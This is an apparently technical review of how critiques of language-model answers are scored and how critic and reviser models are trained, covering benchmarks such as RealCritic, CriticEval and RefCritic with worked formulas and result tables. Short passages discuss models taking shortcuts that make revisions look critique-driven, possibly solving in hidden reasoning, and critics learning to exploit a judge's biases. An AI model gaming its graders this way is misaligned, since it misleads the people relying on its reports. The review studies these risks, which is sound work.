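Whether a reviser should follow its critiques more closely depends on how often they are right. Let *q* be the share of critiques that concern a wrong answer, *r* the share of those answers that the reviser repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils after a false critique. The average change in accuracy per critique is

*qr* − (1 − *q*)*h*,

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *h*/(*r* + *h*).

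In the group discussion that Yang and colleagues tested, *r* was 0.286 and *h* about 0.29, so the critics had to be right slightly more than half the time for review to help. They were right 64.4% of the time. If they had been right less than half the time, the same tendency to change answers would have lowered accuracy.

High adherence is good only when the critiques are accurate. Many of the 2022 constitutional critiques were inaccurate or overstated, so training a reviser to follow such critiques more closely could do harm unless the critiques improved first. A tester can check whether each point of a critique is valid before looking at the revision, then report how often the reviser acts on valid points and how often it acts on invalid ones. A good reviser acts on most of the valid points and few of the invalid ones.

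## Scoring a critique by the improvement it produces

A tester can judge a critique by checking whether its points are true, complete and clear, or by giving it to a reviser and scoring the revision.

The two methods can give different scores. The first grocery critique in Bai and colleagues' transcript got several details wrong, so a strict reader would mark it down, but the revision that followed removed a whole guide to shoplifting. Another critique might describe an error exactly, but in terms the reviser can't use. A reader would rate that critique highly, even though the revision would be no better than the original answer.

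The simplest way to rate a critique from its text is to check only its verdict. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) had models judge whether answers to reasoning and coding questions were right, then compared those verdicts with the known labels. It also had the models correct the answers, but it scored the corrections separately and didn't use them to rate the critiques.

A critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by repeating the verdict test on 100 mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as critic, and having graduate students read the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but the students rated about a third of those as low-quality. Some missed the real error in a wrong solution, and others reported an error in a correct one. The paper's introduction gives the share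 of low-quality critiques that pass the verdict test as about 30%, but the paper's own figures put it at 86% (26.0 of 30.1).

Under their rules, the students marked a critique with a wrong verdict as low-quality only if its analysis contradicted that verdict. A critic that approved a wrong solution and found no fault in any step therefore got a high rating. This shows that people's ratings of critique text can also be misleading if the criteria are poor.

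### Gain and attributable gain

Let *S*(*y*) be the score that a test or a judge gives to an answer *y*. The gain from a critique is then

gain = *S*(*y*₁) − *S*(*y*₀).

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the gain from a revision is +1 when it corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average gain over many revisions measures critique utility, which can also serve as a reward for training critics.

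Gain credits the critique with everything the reviser does, including changes it would have made anyway. A fairer measure subtracts the gain from a direct revision, *y*<sub>d</sub>, of the same answer:

attributable gain = [*S*(*y*₁) − *S*(*y*₀)] − [*S*(*y*<sub>d</sub>) − *S*(*y*₀)] = *S*(*y*₁) − *S*(*y*<sub>d</sub>).

The original answer's score, *S*(*y*₀), cancels out, leaving the same comparison as in the removal test. The tester still needs that score to distinguish answers that the revision corrected from answers that were already right and stayed right.

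In a hypothetical example, a reviser starts with 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. With critiques, it corrects 40 of the wrong answers and makes 8 of the right ones wrong. When told only to "try again", it corrects 30 of the wrong answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain on the wrong answers | 40 | +40 |
| Attributable gain on the wrong answers | 40 − 30 | +10 |
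| Net gain on all 200 answers | 40 − 8 | +32 |
| Attributable net gain, if "try again" spoils nothing | (40 − 8) − 30 | +2 |

All four figures describe the same critiques, but a paper that reported only the first would make them look 20 times as valuable as a paper that reported only the last. The last figure depends on how many right answers the reviser changes to wrong ones when told to "try again". If that number were 15, the attributable net gain would be 32 − 15 = +17. Some revisers abandon right answers when someone merely doubts them, so a tester should run the control on right answers as well as wrong ones.

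The net figures also depend on the share of answers that start out wrong. With 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones, the same rates would produce 40 repaired answers and 72 spoiled ones, a net loss of 32.

### How *RealCritic* scores critiques

*RealCritic* is a benchmark that judges critiques by the corrections that follow them. It has 2,093 questions from eight existing sets, five of mathematics and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. Each test has four steps:

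1. The model receives a question and a solution, without the correct answer.
2. It checks the solution step by step and stops at the first error it finds.
3. It states whether the solution is right. If not, it keeps the steps before the error and rewrites the rest.
4. A program compares the final answer with the known one.

In one example, Dennis and Edward each need 48 minutes to mow a lawn and Shawn needs 24, and the question is how many lawns they can mow together in two hours. The model's first solution rounds each person's total down to whole lawns and gets 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. Its critique is that step 3 should not round, because people working together can share a lawn. The corrected solution adds their speeds to get one lawn every 12 minutes, which gives the right answer, 10.

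The benchmark's formula for a model's performance is

performance = E<sub>*x*</sub>[𝟙(*y*<sub>correction</sub>)], with (*y*<sub>critic</sub>, *y*<sub>correction</sub>) drawn from *P*(· | *x*, *s*, *I*).

Here *x* is the question, *s* the solution, *I* the instruction to criticise and correct, and *P* the model's distribution over outputs. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the corrected answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over questions. A single output contains both the critique and the correction, so the score depends on both how well the model criticises and how well it revises.

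The researchers used three settings. In self-critique, the model works on its own solution. In cross-critique, it works on other models' solutions, about half of which are correct. In the iterative setting, it repeats either task for several rounds. The wrong solutions for cross-critique came from the strongest model that got a question wrong, because these usually contained more detailed reasoning to criticise. The correct solutions came from the weakest model that got it right, because these often contained dubious steps that might tempt a critic to object.

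The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets. The first column is the model's accuracy when it simply answers the questions.

| Model | Answering alone | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
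| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique made five of the six models, all from 2024, less accurate. On a given set, most models changed fewer than 5% of their answers from wrong to right, and often changed more than 10% from right to wrong. The researchers present o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, as the exception.

o1-mini is a doubtful exception. Its gain after self-critique comes largely from college mathematics and ARC, a set of school science questions. Answering alone, it scored 20.1% and 68.1% on these, while the other five models scored at least 40.1% and 86.7%. It was the best of the six on olympiad problems, so its low scores on these easier questions probably came from how it presented its answers or how the program read them, rather than from their difficulty. Without these two sets, o1-mini loses an average of 2.9 points after self-critique, similar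 to the other models' losses.

In cross-critique, about half of the supplied solutions were right, and every model finished above 50%, with gains of 5.1 to 15.6 points. But four of the six models would have done better by ignoring the supplied solution and answering the question themselves, which would have given them the accuracy in the first column. Mistral Large gained 2.1 points over answering alone. o1-mini gained 6.3, but this advantage also disappears without the two suspect sets. Answering alone differs slightly from direct revision, since the model doesn't see the earlier solution, but it is the nearest thing to a control in the study.

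The researchers also ran a version with only wrong solutions, and three models corrected between 37.5% and 41.5% of them. Their rates were above 54% on ARC and below 20% on olympiad problems. These models could answer most ARC questions unaided, so much of their success there may have come from solving the questions again.

Three of the models became steadily less accurate with repeated rounds. The prompt for each new round asked whether the model was sure of its critique and prohibited copying it, so some of the decline may have come from pressure to change a critique that was already right.

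#### Checking for shortcuts

A model could get a good score without relying on its critique, so Tang and colleagues wrote a check for two such shortcuts. In the first, the model solves the problem and only then criticises the solution. In the second, it names a flaw but avoids it instead of repairing it, for example by switching to a different method. They gave the check to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B.

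Human experts reviewed 100 outputs and found that 98% followed the intended order and fixed the flaw identified in the critique. The researchers therefore didn't make this check a required part of the benchmark. With two failures in 100, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the sample is too small to tell much about any one of the six models.

The check also covers only what the model writes down. o1-mini could solve the problem in its hidden reasoning, then write a critique that leads to the answer it had already found. More generally, the check can show that a revision adheres to the critique without showing that the critique caused the revision.

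### Finding the wrong step without understanding the error

Another way to test a critic is to ask it to find the first error in a solution. Human annotators have marked the first wrong step in thousands of mathematical solutions, so a program can score the critic's choice. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind *RealCritic*, reports that this test can also be too easy to pass, because some critics chose the right step without understanding what was wrong with it.

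In one case, a critic correctly identified step 2 as the first error in a solution to a handshake problem. It then got the problem's structure wrong and corrected the answer to 22, when the right answer was 12. In another, a critic correctly identified the error in step 3 of a geometric series calculation but gave a wrong sum. A reviser that followed either critique would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

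The researchers therefore changed the scoring so that a critic had to identify the error and also write a correction that reached the right answer. They give three examples of the problem but don't report how common it was.

They also accepted a step immediately before or after the one the annotators had marked, because annotators can reasonably disagree about where an error begins. For example, in one solution to a remainder problem, the error could lie in step 3, which identifies a pattern, or in step 4, which applies it. This tolerance is fair to critics, but in a four-step solution three of the four steps can count as correct, and the score then depends mostly on the correction.

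The study used a similar rule to choose training data. Critics had a correct reference solution while they wrote these critiques. Some approved every step except the last, apparently rejecting that one because the final answer didn't match the reference, and didn't identify the actual error. To remove such cases, the researchers kept a critique only if the model, acting as a checker without the reference, judged its correction fully right. About half of the critiques passed. In a smaller trial with 10,000 training examples, leaving out this filter lowered the trained critic's score for finding errors from 40.2 to 37.2, and its accuracy in correcting them from 56.8% to 56.0%.

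Requiring a valid correction makes a critic less likely to pass by guessing which step is wrong. A valid correction still doesn't prove that the critic understood the error, since a critic that can solve the problem on its own could write a good correction after a poor diagnosis.

### Whether text ratings predict improvement

If critiques with better ratings reliably led to better revisions, testers could rate the critiques and skip the revisions. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tested whether they do. Their models are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest, but the studies' difficulties still apply.

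Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced a rating called MetaCritique. It breaks a critique into its smallest separate claims and calculates two scores. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true. Recall is the share of claims in a reference critique, written by GPT-4, that the critique also makes. The overall rating combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

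To test the rating, the researchers had GPT-4 revise each answer twice, using a different model-written critique each time. GPT-4 and human judges then compared the two revisions, and both preferred the one based on the higher-rated critique more often. This is reasonable evidence that the rating predicts which of two critiques will help more. Because the reviser and the original answer stay the same, the comparison is also a better test of the critiques than a raw gain would be.

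However, the rating gives every claim equal weight. Suppose a reference critique makes seven points, one of which is that a recipe calls for a poisonous mushroom. A critique with only that point has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7, for an F1 of 0.25. A critique that makes the other six points but misses the mushroom scores 0.92, even though the first critique would improve the revision far more.

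This may help explain why human critiques scored poorly. They had the highest precision of any source in the study's ranking, at 83.19, but their F1 was 64.02, below GPT-3.5's 68.72. Human critiques made 3.31 claims on average, while the models' made 8.10. The researchers didn't compare revisions based on the two kinds of critique, so there is no evidence that the human critiques were less useful.

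#### Similar ratings, very different corrections

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings with outcomes more directly. Two models revised the same answers using critiques from three sources. The table covers mathematics and coding. GPT-4 rated the critiques from 1 to 10, and the last two columns give the percentage of revised answers that were correct.

| Who wrote the critique | Text rating | Correct after revision by InternLM2 20B | Correct after revision by Llama 2 70B |
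|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
| InternLM2 20B | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Human annotators, from GPT-4 drafts | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% |

The order is the same in every column, and Lan and colleagues conclude that better-rated critiques lead to better corrections. But the gains in correct answers are far from proportional to the gains in rating. With InternLM2 as reviser, a rise of 5.29 in the rating brought 3 more correct answers per 100, and a further rise of 0.47 brought 40 more.

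The ratings themselves explain part of this. The researchers fixed the human critiques' score at 8.00 in advance and had GPT-4 rate other critiques relative to it. The 7.53 may also be a misprint. InternLM2's critiques scored 6.03 across all nine of the benchmark's tasks and 6.85 on the five tasks outside mathematics and coding, which implies about 5.0 for the four mathematics and coding tasks. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives 2.23, almost exactly the figure in the table. Even with 5.0 in place of 7.53, the jump in corrections is far larger than the ratings would predict.

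The human critiques probably also revealed more of the answer. GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the mathematics and coding critiques, which annotators then checked and edited. These critiques might state the right result or supply a line of working code. InternLM2 didn't have the correct answers when it criticised its own work. The study doesn't report how many of the human critiques contained the answer, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pointing out the error and how much from supplying the solution. A tester could find out by deleting final answers and replacement code from the critiques and running the revisions again.

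Lan and colleagues included a condition without feedback, so the gain attributable to critiques can be calculated. Averaged over the models they tested, 14.44% of mathematics and coding answers were correct after direct revision, 13.01% after revision from self-critiques and 43.66% after revision from human critiques. The attributable gain was −1.4 points for self-critiques and +29.2 points for human critiques. On the other five tasks, which included translation and summaries, GPT-4 gave direct revisions an average rating of 5.16, compared with 5.48 for revisions from self-critiques and 7.12 for those from human critiques. The slight benefit of self-critiques on these tasks fits the idea that models can improve the style or coverage of a text more easily than they can find an error in their own reasoning.

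The text ratings also depended on having good critiques to compare against. GPT-4's ratings of critiques correlated with human ratings at 0.66 with a human reference critique and at 0.47 without one. A tester who must produce a good critique for every answer saves little work by skipping the revisions.

#### When critiques lower quality

In the earliest of the three studies, *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT revised its own answers to a varied set of Chinese-language tasks. The critiques came from ChatGPT itself, GPT-4 or CritiqueLLM, a small model the researchers had trained on critiques written by GPT-4. None of the critics had a reference answer, but GPT-4 used one when it later scored the answers.

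| Critic | Overall | Logical reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 6.385 | 5.318 | 6.160 |
| ChatGPT | 6.300 | 5.045 | 5.760 |
| GPT-4 | 6.545 | 4.455 | 6.200 |
| CritiqueLLM | 6.530 | 5.136 | 6.000 |

The quality of ChatGPT's answers fell slightly after it revised them using its own critiques, but rose when it used critiques from the other two critics. The study did not include revisions made without a critique, so the fall after self-critique might have come from the critiques or from revising at all.

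The critic that helps most on average can still be the wrong choice for a particular kind of task. GPT-4's critiques produced the largest average improvement, but ChatGPT's logical reasoning score fell by 0.863 after them, the biggest fall in any task category. Ke and colleagues checked failures of their own model and found that it had written misleading critiques of the reasoning, but they didn't examine GPT-4's failures in the same way.

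### Where outcome scores go wrong

A strong reviser can make a critique look valuable even if the critique added nothing. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 critiqued and corrected a set of answers, which raised the share that were right from 48.37% to 69.96%, a gain of 21.6 points. But GPT-4 did better, at 74.33%, when it answered the benchmark's questions itself, without the earlier answers or its critiques of them.

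Subtracting the result of a direct revision, made without a critique, deals with this problem. But when the reviser is strong, the critique has little left to add, as in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests. To allow for this, the score can be the share of answers still wrong after direct revision that the critique helps correct. In the invented example, 70 answers are still wrong after "try again", and the critique leads to 10 more corrections, or 14% of the 70.

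A good critique can score poorly if the reviser is weak. The same human critiques in *CRITICEVAL* led to correct answers 50.50% of the time with one reviser and 42.34% with the other. In Jiang, Liu and colleagues' exact-length tests, Qwen3 14B usually failed even though the feedback was never wrong, so an outcome score would have ranked a faultless critic near the bottom. Testers comparing critics should therefore give all the critiques to the same reviser, and ideally repeat the comparison with a second one. *RealCritic* doesn't allow this because each model revises from its own critiques, so a low score could mean that the model criticised badly or that it criticised well but revised badly.

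A critic that knows the answer can get a perfect score by stating it. This is fine for a user who only wants the right answer, but not for a test of whether the critic can explain errors or whether the reviser can act on an explanation. A suitable control is to give the reviser the correct answer with no explanation. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, notes that gave only the answer corrected most wrong answers when the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning, so a full critique would have to correct even more to show that its explanation helped. With essays and other open-ended writing, a critic can raise its score in much the same way by writing the replacement passage itself.

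Outcome scores also depend on the judge. A program that compares final answers gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for such cases when labelling their data, and people reviewed the cases where its output differed from the automatic labels.

When the task is writing, the judge is usually another model, whose scores may be biased. GPT-4 wrote some of the critiques in Ke and colleagues' study and also scored the revisions, so it may have given higher scores to changes it suggested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that their judge gave higher scores to polished prose.

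A false critique can score well even when the revisions are judged perfectly. It can prompt a reviser to reread its answer and find a real mistake, and the critique then gets credit for the improvement. This may be acceptable when only the revised answers matter. But if people will read the critiques to understand the revisions, as Bai and colleagues intended, someone also has to check the critiques for accuracy.

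## Training critics and revisers so that critiques are acted on

If a critique is worth the improvement it causes, a developer can train a critic to cause more improvement. Recent methods share four steps:

1. The critic writes several critiques of the same answer.
2. A reviser rewrites the answer from each critique, sometimes more than once.
3. A judge or a program scores the revisions, and each critique earns a reward based on its own revisions.
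4. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that earned the most.

For the last step, most of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It compares each critique's reward, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, with the rewards of the other critiques in its group:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

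Training makes critiques with a positive *A*<sub>*i*</sub> more likely and those with a negative *A*<sub>*i*</sub> less likely. If four critiques of one answer score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6, so the first becomes more likely and the last two less likely.

This comparison removes much of the reward that isn't due to the critique. All four critiques address the same answer and go to the same reviser, so any improvement the reviser would have made anyway raises all four rewards by about the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels it. But the group doesn't include a direct revision, so even the highest-scoring critique may be worse than none. If the reviser ignores all four critiques, the rewards differ only by chance, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies those differences.

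### Critique utility as a reward

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, defined critique utility as the probability that a revision made from the critique beats the original answer:

CU(*c* | *y*₀, *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ ≻ *y*₀),

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and the reviser generates *y*₁ from *x*, *y*₀ and *c*. To estimate it, they had the reviser write *M* revisions and averaged the judge's preferences:

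CU ≈ (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> PS(*y*<sub>1,*j*</sub>, *y*₀).

The preference score, PS, is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. For example, if a judge prefers four of five revisions to the original answer but prefers the original to the fifth, the utility is 4/5 = 0.8. If the fifth were a tie, the utility would be 4.5/5 = 0.9.

In their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters saw only the prompt and the answer. They wrote four critiques of each answer, and the Llama model that had written the answer made five revisions from each critique. Qwen2.5-72B compared every revision with the original twice, in both orders, so each utility is an average of ten judgments. Training then moves the critic towards

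*p**(*c*) ∝ *p*(*c*) exp(CU(*c*)/*β*),

where *p*(*c*) is the untrained critic's probability of writing *c*, and a smaller *β* allows a larger change. With *β* at 0.5, for example, a critique with a utility of 0.8 would become about 2.7 times as likely as before relative to one with a utility of 0.3.

The table shows utility on new prompts, multiplied by 100, with Llama 3 8B as critic and GPT-4 as judge.

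| Task | No critique | Untrained critic | Critic trained on critique preferences | Critic trained on utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.2 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 87.0 |
| Summaries | 77.6 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Question answering | 79.9 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 94.2 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 76.2 |
| Coding | 65.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| Overall | 72.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

Direct revision already scored 72.6. The untrained critic added only 3.2 points to that, while the critic trained on utility added 11.7. The gain also appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked. The revisers solved 54.4% of these problems with direct revision, 58.1% with the untrained critic and 71.0% with the trained one.

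The critic in the third column learned from Qwen's judgments of which of two critiques was better, without regard to the revisions, and it barely outperformed direct revision. The two trained critics were also trained with different algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole gap between them. But human evaluators found a similar pattern. They preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques to the other critic's by only 8.5 percentage points, and the resulting revisions by 20.5. For dialogue, they preferred the other critic's critiques.

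Yu and colleagues acknowledge that training only the critic, and not the reviser, is an important limitation. Their critic can learn which feedback its reviser can act on, but it can't help much if the reviser fails even with faultless feedback, as Qwen3 14B usually did in the exact-length tests.

### Rewards for the verdict and for the repair

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, first trained critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, all of which had reached the right verdict on a mathematical solution. With Qwen2.5-14B as both critic and solver, this raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critics often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning, and their advice was vague or merely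 restated the problem.

The researchers therefore continued with reinforcement learning, using two rewards:

reward = *R*<sub>verdict</sub> + *λR*<sub>repair</sub>.

*R*<sub>verdict</sub> is 1 if the critic correctly judges whether the solution is right, and 0 otherwise. *R*<sub>repair</sub> is the share of revisions that reach the right answer, and it counts only when the solution was wrong and the critic judged it wrong. If three of eight revisions are right and *λ* is 1, a critic that correctly rejects a wrong solution receives a reward of 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. The critic is not given the correct answer, which is used only to calculate the rewards.

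This table gives the percentage of problems solved after one round of critique and revision with Qwen2.5-14B. OlympiadBench is a larger collection of competition problems.

| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Trained by imitation | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts for longer | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
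| Or then rewarded for verdicts and repairs | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The last two rows start from the same critic and differ only in the reward, so the repair reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. At least three-quarters of the total improvement came without it. One reason is that the solver revised only the solutions its critic rejected, so more accurate verdicts left more right answers unchanged and sent more wrong ones for revision, regardless of how the critique described the error. With a stronger solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, adding the repair reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered it on the other two sets.

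### Scoring the critique and revision together

Critique utility gives a critique full credit even if the reviser improves something not covered in the critique. Kim and colleagues designed their reward, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore), to withhold that credit. The judge (gpt-oss-120B) receives the prompt, answer, critique and revision. It first scores the critique's validity (including how important the flaw is), adherence, targeted improvement and faithfulness to the instruction, each from 1 to 10.

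The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used to train the critic. The four earlier scores serve as reasoning for the final score, but no formula combines them. The judge is instructed to keep the final score low if the critique is vague or if the revision improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

#### Larger critics and larger revisers

Before training anything, Kim and colleagues compared critics and revisers of different sizes on 1,000 writing prompts from WritingBench. They replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion, keeping the answer and reviser fixed. In a separate comparison, they kept the answer and critique fixed and replaced a reviser of 3 to 8 billion parameters with one of 32 or 70 billion. The table gives the range of changes on a 10-point scale.

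| Change | Rating of the critique | Adherence | Gain in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (five comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser (four comparisons) | Same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

In all five comparisons, larger critics wrote critiques that were rated higher, but adherence to them hardly rose, and it fell in two comparisons. Answer quality improved in all five, but only by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.39 when the reviser was larger. The 0.39 also includes any improvement a larger reviser would have made without a critique.

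A martial arts story shows how a higher-rated critique can be less useful. The smaller critic asked for a few local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and Qwen3-8B made most of them. The larger critic called for a redesign that linked the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the ending. Qwen3-8B borrowed a few symbols from that critique but didn't connect the rival to the climax. The larger critic's critique was rated 9.00 and the smaller critic's 8.33, but the revisions scored 3.50 and 8.75 respectively for adherence. Kim and colleagues chose this case and three others because they fitted the pattern, so the cases don't show how common it is.

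#### An 8B critic against a 120B critic

They then trained Qwen3-8B as a critic for a reviser that was also Qwen3-8B. For comparison, they trained one critic with an outcome-only reward, where the judge compared the revision with the original without seeing the critique. They trained another with a critique-only reward, where the judge rated the critique without seeing a revision. The reviser's original answers scored 72.33 on WritingBench.

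| Critic | Revised answers, reviser untrained | First answers, after training the reviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critique-only reward | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| TAIScore | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| TAIScore, critic and reviser trained in turn | Not tested | 76.72 |

The middle column is the better test of the critiques because everything else stays the same. Compared with direct revision, the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic added 0.52 points, the outcome-only critic added 1.14, and the small TAIScore critic added 1.81. The outcome-only critic therefore did learn something useful, but training on the full score produced a larger gain.

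The substitution test with shuffled critiques used the TAIScore critic. Revisions scored 73.34 with a generic critique and 72.88 with a critique of a different answer. The unrelated critiques did slightly worse than no critique, while the matching ones did much better. This is good evidence that these revisions causally depend on the critique's content.

The last column scores first answers, written without a critique. To train the reviser, the researchers had it revise its own answers, and a judge that couldn't see the critiques picked out revisions that beat the originals. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the revision in each pair more likely and the original less likely. As in the 2022 constitutional method, the pairs didn't include the critiques, so this stage didn't reward Qwen3-8B for following them. It learned to write better first answers, and its score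 rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

The choice of critic also mattered less here. Training the reviser on pairs made with the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic produced a gain of 3.08 points, or 85% of the 3.63-point gain with the TAIScore critic. Kim and colleagues didn't train a reviser on pairs made by direct revision, so some of the gain common to both critics might not depend on critiques.

The difference was clearer in human judgments than on the benchmark. On 50 prompts, the majority of three annotators preferred the answers from the model trained with the TAIScore critic in 35 cases and those from the model trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic in seven. That advantage depended on training the critic for the reviser it would work with. When the researchers trained the critic for Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 3B instead, Qwen3-8B scored only 75.08 or 74.62, lower than with the untrained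 large critic.

### Training critic and reviser together

Kim and colleagues got their best result, 76.72, by alternating between training the critic and training the reviser for three rounds. In each round, they adapted the critic to the current reviser and then trained the reviser on revisions made with the new critic. They argue that a reviser's weaknesses change as it learns, so a fixed critic goes out of date. The 0.76-point gain over a single round is consistent with this, but the reviser also learned from newer versions of its own answers, which might have helped even with a fixed critic.

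In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic together with the agent that used its critiques. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website, doing household chores in a text-based world, running simulated science experiments and answering questions by searching. Separate copies of Qwen3-4B served as agent and critic. The critic received the agent's attempt, its official score and the scoring rules. The agent then tried again with the critique, but not its earlier attempt, included in its instructions, and the researchers used the new score to train both models. This rewarded the agent directly for doing well with a critique, which neither Yu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues attempted.

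| Task | Trained without a critic | Critic frozen | Critic trained too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

Training the critic helped on all four tasks, and a frozen critic was worse than none on two of them. The researchers attribute the frozen critic's poor results to stale critiques. But they appear to have frozen it from the start, in which case it was never trained and its critiques may have been poor all along. Freezing a critic halfway through training would test staleness better.

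#### Second attempts with and without a critique

A second attempt can score higher than the first by luck, so Li and colleagues compared critic-guided attempts with plain resampling, in which the agent tries again without a critique. They ran the second attempt eight times with each method and measured the average change in score from the first attempt.

| Task and stage of training | Resampling | With a critique |
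|---|---|---|
| Shopping, early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| Shopping, middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| Shopping, late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| Science, early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| Science, middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| Science, late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

The near-zero gains from resampling are expected, because fresh attempts by the same agent should on average score the same as its first. The comparison rules out luck as the explanation for the larger gains, but it doesn't show that a critique beats the best of eight fresh attempts. Direct revision looked stronger for Saunders and colleagues in that kind of comparison. The critic also had the official score, while the resampling agent had no feedback. Giving the agent its score without a critique would show how much the critic's diagnosis added.

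The agents also seemed to act on critiques more often as training went on. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that second attempts resolved the issue named in the critique about 75% of the time early in training and 90% to 95% of the time late in training. However, this increase could also come from the agents making fewer mistakes in general, and there is no matching figure for resampled attempts.

#### One model in all three roles

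Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write, criticise and revise web pages. A program tested each page in a browser, and the critic saw the requirements and the code but not the test results. Unlike the other studies, this one includes a control version of the model, trained to write and revise pages without critiques. The table gives scores on two benchmarks, WebRise and WebGen-Bench.

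| Training | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, critiques by prompting | 30.2 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 31.1 |
| Writing and revising | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Writing, criticising and revising | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Adding critiques raised the final score by 1.5 points on WebRise, where the training rewards came from the same kind of test, and by 12.2 on WebGen-Bench. Most of that advantage was already present in the first pages. On WebRise, revising added 2.4 points with critiques and 4.4 without, and on WebGen-Bench it added 4.7 and 4.1. A better first page leaves less to repair, which may explain the small gains from revising. Learning to criticise pages may also have taught the shared model to check requirements while writing a page.

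The critiques still influenced the revisions. When Meng and colleagues paired the same version of the reviser with critics from later in training, its revisions improved. They also found, much as the *RefCritic* researchers had, that the critic did best when it first learned to give correct verdicts and then earned rewards for the reviser's improvement. Revised pages scored 41.5 on WebRise with this order, 40.5 with the verdict reward alone and 38.0 with the improvement reward alone. Early in training, the improvement reward may reflect the reviser's incompetence more than the critique's quality.

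### Risks in the rewards

Most of the rewards for writing come from model judges, and a critic may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Li and colleagues warn that when critic and reviser learn from the same flawed score, both can pick up its flaws. Yu and colleagues tried several judges and got critics of similar quality from all but the least accurate one, but the final scores came from GPT-4, which may share the other judges' biases. For TAIScore, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that neither judge had tied, where guessing would give 50%. The human preferences are stronger evidence that the training didn't just exploit the judge. Browser tests don't depend on taste, but they can reward only what they test. In a check of 300 interactions, they agreed with each of two people about as often as the two agreed with each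 other (88% and 90%, against 92%).

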